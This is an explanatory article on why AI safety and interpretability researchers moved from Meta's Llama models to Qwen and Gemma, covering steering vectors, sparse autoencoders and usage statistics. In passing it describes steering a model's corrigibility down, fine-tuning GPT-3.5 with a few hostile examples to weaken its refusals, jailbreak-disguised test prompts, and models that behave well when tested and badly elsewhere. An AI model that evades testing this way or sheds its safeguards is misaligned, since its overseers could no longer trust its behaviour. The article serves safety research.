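# Why alignment and interpretability researchers moved away from Llama in 2025

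## What safety researchers needed from Llama, and four explanations for leaving it

Llama is a series of large language models from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, first released in February 2023. Until 2025, academic researchers often used Llama models for experiments in two overlapping fields, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). During 2025, much of the new work in both fields started on other models, mainly Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma, from Google. Some large projects continued to use Llama 3.

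Each generation, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, is a *model family*, a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name. These models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their weights (also called parameters, the billions of numbers set during training) and run or alter the models on their own machines.

### Why some experiments need the weights

Researchers using a closed model can send it text and read its replies. That is enough for much safety research, such as asking dangerous questions and counting the refusals. But a model might behave well when tested and badly elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, argues that safeguards based on behaviour alone are not robust to such failures. It also concedes that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough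 to catch them.

*White-box research* reads or changes a model's internals. It relies on *activations*, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers hope to do with such access: watch for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit a model's mechanisms, and predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Commercial interfaces do not supply activations (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024), so researchers who don't work for a model's developer need open-weight models for this work.

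A simple experiment on Llama 2 shows what the access is for. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wanted to turn particular behaviours of a chat model up or down. One was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people change it. They took multiple-choice questions such as whether the model would consent to a change in how it speaks, and wrote out each question twice, once ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and once ending in the other letter. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activations at the answer letter in one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. Averaging over many pairs gives a direction, or "steering vector":

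$$v_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a_L$ stands for the activations at layer $L$, $p_i$ for a question, and $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ for the two answers. Because the two versions differ only in the last letter, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The researchers then added the vector to the model's activations as it answered new questions, and looked at the output.

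On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer over 50 fresh questions was 0.57 with no intervention. Adding the corrigibility vector raised it to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The method didn't work as well for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The effect could still be clear in free conversation. A smaller Llama 2 model agreed that eating only dessert was a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added, and advised against it when the vector was subtracted.

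Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The team loaded the models with a standard library from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and recorded and changed the activations with PyTorch, a common programming framework. A graduate student would easily have the resources to do this.

### What Llama 2 and Llama 3 supplied

Earlier work on steering had often used much weaker models. The method that Panickssery and colleagues built on had been tested only on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with no chat training. Llama 2 gave outsiders something closer to a commercial product. Meta (2023) announced it on 18 July of that year, after receiving more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama. It was free for research and commercial use, included starting code, and came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). According to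 *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta had also trained a 34B model but held it back for lack of time to test its safety.

Each size came in two versions. The base model had only learned to continue text, while the chat model was trained further to be helpful and safe. The pair is valuable to alignment researchers because comparing the two can show what safety training changes. Touvron and colleagues had such uses in mind. They complained that the equivalent training in closed products was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, and that this held back alignment research.

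Llama 3 kept the arrangement and added more sizes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta released 8B and 70B models in April 2024, then updated both as Llama 3.1 that July and added a 405B model, all in base and instruction-following versions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes later releases up to Llama 3.3, including models as small as 1B. Longterm Wiki's *Llama 2* dates Llama 3.3 to 6 December 2024.

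The small models had also become much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 69.4%, about the same as the 68.9% the base Llama 2 70B had scored a year before. The test conditions may not match exactly, but a group that could run only the smallest model now had one that answered such questions roughly as well as the largest model of the previous generation.

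All of these were *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or a piece of one). Meta chose this design over the main alternative, a mixture of experts, to keep training stable. The dense design also made it easy for researchers to plan their hardware. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights and fits on one good GPU. A 70B model needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that well-funded laboratories own. The 405B model needs 810 gigabytes, which takes more than ten such GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe work beyond 70B as a leap in technical difficulty, and they built a shared service, NDIF, on which outsiders can run experiments on such models remotely. In their worked example, a few lines of code force three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and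 the model ends a sentence about truth with "lie".

Llama was never the only choice. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU. The smallest Llama 2 model scores 45.3%, so most of these papers seem to have used models weaker than any Llama 2 model, although part of that period came before Llama 2's release. The move away from Llama therefore mainly concerns researchers who wanted capable models, especially chat models.

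### Which research uses open models, and who does it

The best evidence on what researchers do with downloaded weights comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For each of eight open model families, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. It kept the 258 papers, across all eight families, that needed the weights.

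Over 67% of those papers fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. About 27% examined a model's internals, and 27% compressed a model to run on less hardware (a paper could fall into more than one category). Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. CSET also reviewed 137 papers on closed models for comparison, and the work in them was almost entirely prompting.

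Safety researchers use fine-tuning to make *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test methods for finding or removing it. Closed models are sometimes adequate for this work. Miller and colleagues describe one team that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only a handful of hostile examples. But such services offer few settings and don't let researchers see what changes inside the model. Their terms can also change, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. OpenAI halved the amount of training data it accepted while the CSET study was under way.

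The study doesn't measure Llama's share of research, because it sampled papers separately for each model family. Its appendix has a cruder count of papers that had at least two citations and named a family by the turn of 2025: 522 for Llama 2, 226 for Llama 3 and 35 for the first Qwen. Some of these papers may name a model without using it, and the Qwen figure includes irrelevant matches. All eight families in the study date from April 2024 or earlier, and the papers come from computer science in general, not just safety research. The study does show that the typical user just before the move away from Llama was a university group, often with a company partner, that fine-tuned a model of modest size.

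### Four explanations

One possible reason for such a group to start its next project on another model is Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025 only as large *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) models. An MoE model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, as *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (2025) notes of Llama 4. The parameters used for a token are called *active parameters*, but the machine must still hold all the others in memory. If Llama 4 drove researchers away, use of Llama should hold up until April 2025, and new projects should start on other models after that. Groups with one or two GPUs should leave first, especially those that fine-tune. People who only send prompts to a model on somebody else's server would have little reason to move.

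This explanation is incomplete. Llama 3.1 8B was still available after Llama 4 came out, so a disappointing release could push away only researchers who wanted a newer model. It doesn't explain why the older one was no longer good enough. Publication dates can also mislead, because researchers choose a model months before their paper appears. A May 2025 paper that uses Qwen almost certainly reflects a decision made before Llama 4 came out.

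The explanation based on Gemma's tools starts earlier, in July 2024, when Google began supplying ready-made *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) for Gemma. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. If the tools drew researchers away from Llama, the movement should begin in the second half of 2024, stay mostly within interpretability, and go to Gemma. Researchers who fine-tune models should be largely unaffected, and laboratories able to train their own SAEs could stay with Llama. The tools would not explain a move to Qwen. Researchers can also study a model that lacks ready-made SAEs by training their own. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language interact inside models, used Google's SAEs for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and trained 60 more to cover Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5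 7B.

Another possible explanation is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek supplied open ones from early 2025. If this explanation is right, researchers who study chains of thought should have moved first, starting in January 2025. They ask, for example, whether the written reasoning reflects what the model does, or whether a monitor can rely on it. Researchers studying how a model refuses a request in a single reply could have stayed on Llama 3.

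DeepSeek also released *distilled* models, smaller ones trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, and built some of them on Llama, so wanting a reasoning model was not by itself a reason to give up Llama. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a shared European cluster that 16 interpretability researchers tried out in May and June 2025. The models they used most were GPT-2 and DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 8B. This is weak evidence of preference, because the operators had chosen which models to load, and users did ask for compact Qwen and Gemma models. Demand for reasoning models can therefore explain the move away from Llama only in combination with something else, such as better or more convenient reasoning models in the Qwen line.

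The last explanation, *comparability*, is a reason to stay with Llama, so it can only explain why researchers left late or in part. Comparability is the ability to set a new result beside earlier ones because both used the same model and conditions. By the end of 2024 researchers had published many Llama results, and anyone who switched models could make less use of them. If comparability mattered, follow-up studies should stay on Llama longest, while questions with no earlier Llama results to match should move first. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) fits this pattern. It extends the steering experiment described above to the 70B model, and it still used Llama 2 in July 2025, two years and several releases after Llama 2 came out. Comparability would also draw researchers to a rival model once enough results had accumulated there, so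 the move away from Llama could start slowly and finish quickly.

### What "leaving" can mean

Researchers can drop Llama altogether, or they can keep it and add other model families, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* does. A finding that holds in three families is more convincing than one that holds in only one. A field can also start new lines of work on Qwen or Gemma while existing work continues on Llama, without anyone abandoning it.

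Llama's share of model uses can fall even if no researchers stop using it. Suppose ten papers a year use only Llama, and the next year ten papers each use Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Llama's share falls from 100% to a third, although every paper still uses it. If instead the ten Llama papers continue and ten new papers use only Qwen, Llama's share falls to half. Only a record of what the same groups used before and after would show that they had dropped Llama.

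*Derivative models*, meaning adapted versions of a released model, make counting even harder. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B has Meta's architecture and started from Meta's weights, but it carries DeepSeek's name and behaves like a reasoning model. Its users could reasonably be counted either as still using Llama or as having left for DeepSeek.

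## How far use moved from Llama, 2024 to 2026

Llama's share of open-model use has fallen since 2024 by almost every measure. How much it fell, and when, depends on whether the measure is downloads, derivative models or research papers.

### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. It counts any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. Qwen's total downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, at 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Qwen's monthly downloads must have passed Llama's before September, because Qwen had to catch up with Llama's earlier lead in total downloads.

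Downloads are a noisy measure of use. A lab that copies a model to its own cluster and experiments on it for a year adds one download, while an automated software test that fetches a fresh copy adds one every time it runs. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated tests inflate the totals, especially for small models.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used cleaner data from June 2020 to August 2025, which count each user at most once per model per day. But they found that automatic software kept downloading old models that hardly anyone used. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had set up tests that fetch a small old model called OPT-125M. The main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old. By this measure, the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI has dropped steeply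 since 2022. But the figures include image and search models, so they are weak evidence about Llama in particular. The one-year limit also excludes Llama 2 starting in July 2024 and the first Llama 3 models starting in April 2025, so it misses any researchers who kept using them.

In Lambert and Brand's data, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which fit on one good GPU, make up 33.8% of downloads, more than any other size class. In May 2026 the most downloaded model of this size was still Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 152.4 million downloads, ahead of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with 133.8 million and Qwen3 8B with 63 million. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models. Qwen owes much of its overall lead to smaller models, such as a 2B model that also reads images (206.8 million) and a 1.5B text model (175 million), and automated tests inflate the counts of small models most. The fact that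 Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 is therefore weak evidence that anyone who studied an 8B Llama had switched.

Derivative models are better evidence, because somebody had to choose a parent model and adapt it. Lambert and Brand found them through a tag in which the uploader names the parent. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Some spam got past the filters and accounts for most of a sudden jump in Qwen's share in June 2024, but the long rise afterwards doesn't depend on that month.

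Llama's share of use fell even more among people who never handle the weights. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' prompts to models on other companies' servers. In January 2025, Llama processed 37.4% of the tokens that OpenRouter sent to open models. By August, no Llama model was among the ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied monthly figures. These users don't need a model that fits on their own GPU, so the size of the Llama 4 models can hardly explain why they left.

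### Research papers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the best count of use in research. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used a trained classifier to separate models used in a paper from those only mentioned. The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of test passages. These two steps left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026, in all fields of science.

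About 60% of the papers used more than one model family. Among these, Llama's share peaked at 58.7% in 2024 and fell to 41.3% in the first half of 2026, when Qwen's was 62.1% and Gemma's 14.6%. Among papers that used a single family, Llama's share peaked later, at 12.0% in 2025, then fell to 8.6%, while Qwen reached 22.0% and Gemma only 1.9%. The single-family figures better reflect what researchers prefer, since a team comparing many models may include Llama just for completeness.

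Much of Qwen's rise came from China. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, after adjustment for research field, 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used a non-Chinese open-weight model, such as Llama or Gemma. The true gap may be narrower, because author country was missing for about 60% of the Qwen papers from 2026. Still, a typical research group in Europe or North America had probably moved less far from Llama than the worldwide totals suggest.

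Counting all papers since 2018, Llama is still well ahead in computational linguistics. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Meta's models appear in 15,126 of them, Qwen in 8,788 and Google's open models in 4,372. These totals aren't broken down by year and include papers from before Qwen became popular. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions of open-weight models of known size. Llama 3.1 8B still has the most downloads in this size class.

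Llama was still ahead in 2026 in one recent count. A software tool produced Keenable's report *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) automatically at a user's request, by searching the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, up to 24 August 2026. Llama's share of papers peaked at 2.66% in the last quarter of 2024. In the unfinished third quarter of 2026, its share was 1.92% and Qwen's was 1.30%.

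This result and Dunivin's can both be correct. Researchers often name a model only in the body of a paper, and Keenable's tool missed all such cases. It also did not check whether researchers had used the models they named. Llama may appear in more abstracts even if more papers use Qwen in their experiments. Dunivin's count is the better guide to which models researchers used.

The same tool produced a second report, *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* (2026), with the opposite headline. This time the tool used 1,499 search results, not a complete listing, and found only 67 mentions of models for 2026. Qwen had 20 of them and Llama 12, but these counts can't establish which family was ahead. Even in a random sample, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in five if the two families were equally common. This sample wasn't random, and it contained no Qwen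 papers for 2024, although the first count had found some from that year. According to the report, its 2026 papers may also include too much work focused on Qwen.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Llama's share of papers fell as the total grew quickly, but the number of papers using it did not fall. In Dunivin's data, 11,963 multi-family papers from the first half of 2026 used Llama. The previous three years had 65,274 multi-family papers in total. Llama's share never exceeded 58.7% in any year, so at most about 12,800 of them a year used it on average. Researchers therefore published almost as many multi-family papers using Llama in six months of 2026 as in an average year of the previous three.

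Llama's downloads held up too. In March 2025 all the American models in Lambert and Brand's data had 177 million downloads. Llama had at most that many, so it must have gained at least 147 million in the six months before Qwen passed it. It gained 152 million in the six months after. The pace may still have slowed somewhat, because the first figure is a minimum and because Lambert and Brand stopped filtering out suspicious spikes in August 2025. Over the year to March 2026, downloads of all the models they track grew sixfold, so Llama's steady downloads became a much smaller share of the total. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from early 2026, describes Llama models as still by far the most downloaded Western ones, although Meta no longer updated or supported them.

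The same could be true of derivatives, but Lambert and Brand give only percentages for those.

### Counts of safety and interpretability papers

No one appears to have published a year-by-year count of the model families used in alignment or interpretability papers. A few studies come close.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about how models behave, which a language model extracted from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The findings from the 2025 papers concentrate on language models from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. Researchers submitted those papers in autumn 2024, so they chose their models before most of Qwen's rise. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers the security of AI agents, a neighbouring field. Llama appears in 137 of the papers it reviews, exactly half, and Mistral's models appear in 17.5%, but these figures don't show whether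 use changed over time.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers interpretability, but only studies of what models know about syntax. About 30% of the results it collected concern BERT, which Google released in 2018, and variants of BERT bring the figure to 58%. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, its strength as a baseline and its suitability for many research questions. Researchers in at least one part of interpretability have evidently kept working on an old model for years. If those who study Llama do the same, they will leave it later than the general counts suggest.

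The general counts show roughly when a group starting a new project would have found more Qwen-based than Llama-based work, both in recent papers and in adapted models. They don't show which model the group chose, because safety papers are a small part of the literature. A laboratory could have dropped Llama in 2024 or kept using it throughout 2026 without visibly changing totals of this size.

### When the decline began

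Llama's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, and its share of titles and abstracts peaked in the last quarter of that year. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so it can't have started either decline. Given the delay before publication, the fall in Llama's share of abstracts from early 2025 suggests some researchers had turned to other models during 2024.

August 2024 is a favorable starting point for Llama, because Llama 3.1 had come out in July and people were making their first adaptations of it, so some fall was likely. But Llama's share didn't recover. Lambert and Brand describe it as holding at about 10% from roughly May 2025, a month after Llama 4, so most of the drop in derivatives had probably happened before then. They trace Qwen's gains to Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024.

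Llama 4 could still have added to the decline. Llama's share of single-family papers was higher in 2025 than in 2024 and fell only in 2026. Allowing for the same delay, that fits researchers deciding to leave during 2025. But because Dunivin's figures are yearly, they can't separate the effect of Llama 4, released in April, from that of Qwen3, released later that month.

Some of the decline may have happened simply because language models normally fall out of use as they age. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers whose authors had used the model. Use of a typical model rises after release, peaks and then falls, and this cycle is getting shorter. Models released in 2019 took about four years to peak, and those released in 2023 took about a year and a half. On that schedule,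 Llama 2 would have peaked around the start of 2025. The time to peak fell by an average of 27% with each later release year. If that continued, Llama 3.1 would have peaked in late summer 2025, whatever Meta released next. These dates are rough because they apply averages to individual models. Researchers would probably have moved on from Llama 3 before long anyway, but this doesn't explain why so many chose Qwen or Gemma over a newer Llama.

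## July 2024 to March 2025: Gemma is released with interpretability tools

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its new Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), stated that the aim was to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open research into the inner workings of language models. Llama's share of new derivative models peaked the following month. This timing is consistent with the tools drawing researchers away from Llama, but whether they could have moved many researchers depends on what an SAE does and how hard it is to make one.

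### How a sparse autoencoder works

At any one layer, a model's activations for a token are a list of a few thousand numbers. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, not to one concept each as researchers once hoped. SAEs are based on the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers, and that only a few of the model's concepts matter for any given token. In Google DeepMind's example, a model writing about omelettes will probably use the concept of eggs but not relativity.

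An SAE breaks activations down into such directions in two steps. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on the release, write them as:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activations $x$ by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned constants to produce $f(x)$, a much longer list that gives the strength of each "feature". The narrowest SAEs for Gemma 2 9B turn 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. The function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, so only a small number of features stay active. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The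 result, $\hat{x}$, approximates the original activations.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. With a high $\lambda$, the SAE describes each token with a handful of features, which is easier to read but loses information. With a low $\lambda$, it keeps more information, but so many features are active that the description may be no easier to understand than the raw activations. No setting suits every purpose, so Google published several versions of each SAE at different levels of sparsity.

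An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts. After training, researchers (or another language model) label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature in Gemma 2 responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

The SAE training loss does not reward features for being meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing. They scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably make an SAE more useful in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more direct test on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation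 in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features.

### Why an SAE fits only one model

An SAE's encoder needs an input of a fixed length. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer and Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, so an SAE for one can't be used on the other. Each model also develops its own directions during training. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B have the same width, but a direction that represents idioms in Gemma would be an arbitrary mixture of concepts in Qwen. Directions also differ between layers of a single model, so covering a whole model takes dozens of SAEs.

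SAEs trained on a base model can often be used on its fine-tuned versions too. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B by replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. SAEs trained on the base model harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has.

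So SAEs make it harder to switch model families than most methods do. Researchers can recompute the steering vectors described earlier for a new model in minutes on one GPU, but they need someone with far more computing power to train a full set of SAEs.

### What Google released

Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. They cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that each layer passes to the next) at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 27B model, Google trained SAEs at only three of the 46 layers. It also trained some on the chat version of the 9B model, again at three layers. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million features.

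Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, it took about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, about as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Activations take up so much space because every token produces thousands of numbers at every place the team wanted to study. For one place in one layer of the 9B model, the activations from eight billion tokens, the usual amount of text for one SAE, fill about 100 tebibytes.

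No university group could easily have repeated this work. Lieberum and colleagues said they released the SAEs because the high cost of training them limited what researchers outside industry could attempt. Earlier SAE work had mostly covered very small models, or a single layer of larger ones. Google also supplied a tutorial, an online demo on the website Neuronpedia, where visitors can browse features, and a list of open problems. These included detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards) and comparing SAEs with steering vectors. Students willing to use Gemma 2 could start on one of these problems immediately.

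### How free tools affect the choice of model

The clearest statement that releasing these tools drew researchers to Gemma comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), a Stanford-led comparison of methods for controlling models. To save on training costs, Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs, so they used Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They left out the 27B model because its SAEs had no published feature labels.

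*SAEBench*, which appeared two months later, is weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B and evaluated some of Google's SAEs, but they trained their own for the main comparison. Their other model was not Llama but Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth of Gemma's size, and they focused on Gemma because it was closer to models in real use. Since most earlier SAE work used very small models, Gemma Scope may have drawn as many researchers away from Pythia and GPT-2 as from Llama.

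For *When Safety Speaks a Language*, from August 2026, two researchers at Leibniz University Hannover wanted to study several model families, but only one had the tools they wanted. They asked why safety training that works in English often works less well in other languages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B potentially harmful questions in eight languages, and had other language models judge whether each answer was harmful. They then searched every layer for the SAE features whose strength best predicted a harmful answer, and for those that best predicted the language of the question.

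They used Google's SAEs for Gemma and trained their own for the other two models, 32 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, an eighth of what Google used for its narrowest SAEs, and covered only the residual stream. The results were still good by the usual measure, with Llama and Qwen keeping about 98–99% of their predictive performance when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the real activations.

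In Llama and Qwen, the directions of the harm and language features grew more similar towards the last layers, while in Gemma they stayed largely separate. Switching off the five strongest harm features for Hindi questions cut harmful answers from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama and from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen, but because the harm and language features overlapped, both models also tended to stop answering in Hindi. In Gemma, harmful answers fell less, from 10.9% to 7.5%, and the model kept answering in Hindi.

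The study attributes the contrast to the models, but the SAEs differed too. Gemma's had 16,384 features per layer, Llama's had twice as many and Qwen's seven times as many. Google had also trained Gemma's SAEs with a different method and on different text. Some of Gemma's apparent separation of harm from language could therefore come from the SAEs. Downloading SAEs for one model and training new ones for the others saves work but makes the models harder to compare.

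*From Insight to Action* (2026) also uses public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and a newly trained one for Qwen3, which had none. Training is easier for groups that need only one layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 500 million tokens reached most of their final quality on many measures after 50 million. Free tools made Gemma 2 the easiest model to study, but researchers with a good reason to study another model could train their own SAEs.

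### Llama had tools too

Llama got full SAE coverage about three months after Gemma. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, October 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, released 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of the base Llama 3.1 8B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, a January 2025 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, added SAEs for one layer of each model.

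| Release | Date | Every layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 27B (three layers), chat version of 9B (three layers) |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | none |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | none | Llama 3.1 8B (layer 19), Llama 3.3 70B (layer 50) |

After October 2024, a lack of tools is a much weaker explanation for researchers leaving Llama models of about 8 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares public SAE collections, lists the same positions within each layer for Llama Scope as for Gemma Scope. Researchers already working on Llama 3.1 8B therefore had little reason to switch models to get SAEs. The Hannover team trained its 32 Llama SAEs nearly two years after Llama Scope came out and doesn't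 cite it, so their work doesn't prove that Llama lacked tools.

Google still had the advantages of a 2B model for groups with little hardware and SAEs at several layers of a 27B model. The only Llama model above 8B with SAEs had them at a single layer. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues cited both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, but named only Google's releases as the main open resources for larger models.

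Gemma's SAEs may also have been easier to use. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) ran its main safety experiments on Gemma 2 9B and added Llama 3.1 8B as a check. It warns that the software library used to load Llama Scope did not automatically apply the stored thresholds and rescaling. Skipping any of these steps produced meaningless features. An experienced team can fix this quickly, but a newcomer might conclude that the method doesn't work on Llama.

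### Doubts about the value of SAEs

In early 2025, several teams found that SAEs did worse than much simpler methods, which may have given researchers less reason to choose a model for its SAEs. Most of this evidence came from experiments on Gemma 2.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in 9B. They tested how well each method could make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, scored 0.615. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations,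 much like the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, scored 0.239, and SAEs scored 0.165.

SAEs also did badly at detecting whether a passage contained a concept. They scored 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the subtraction method scored 0.942. Part of the problem was the features' labels, which a language model had written and which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

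In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, several of whom had built Gemma Scope less than eight months earlier, published negative results on SAEs. They tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each activation. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, disguised with jailbreaks the classifiers had never seen. They expected SAEs to do well on the test examples because a classifier based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

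Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on the same scale of 0.5 to 1. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs were useful for checking the data, however. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions.

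The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. The team based this on other groups' results as well as its own. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data.

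In the online discussion of the results, Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the reasoning. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe, so the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had based its decision on accumulated failures, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Marks seems right about the single experiment, but his objection doesn't address the broader pattern of failures.

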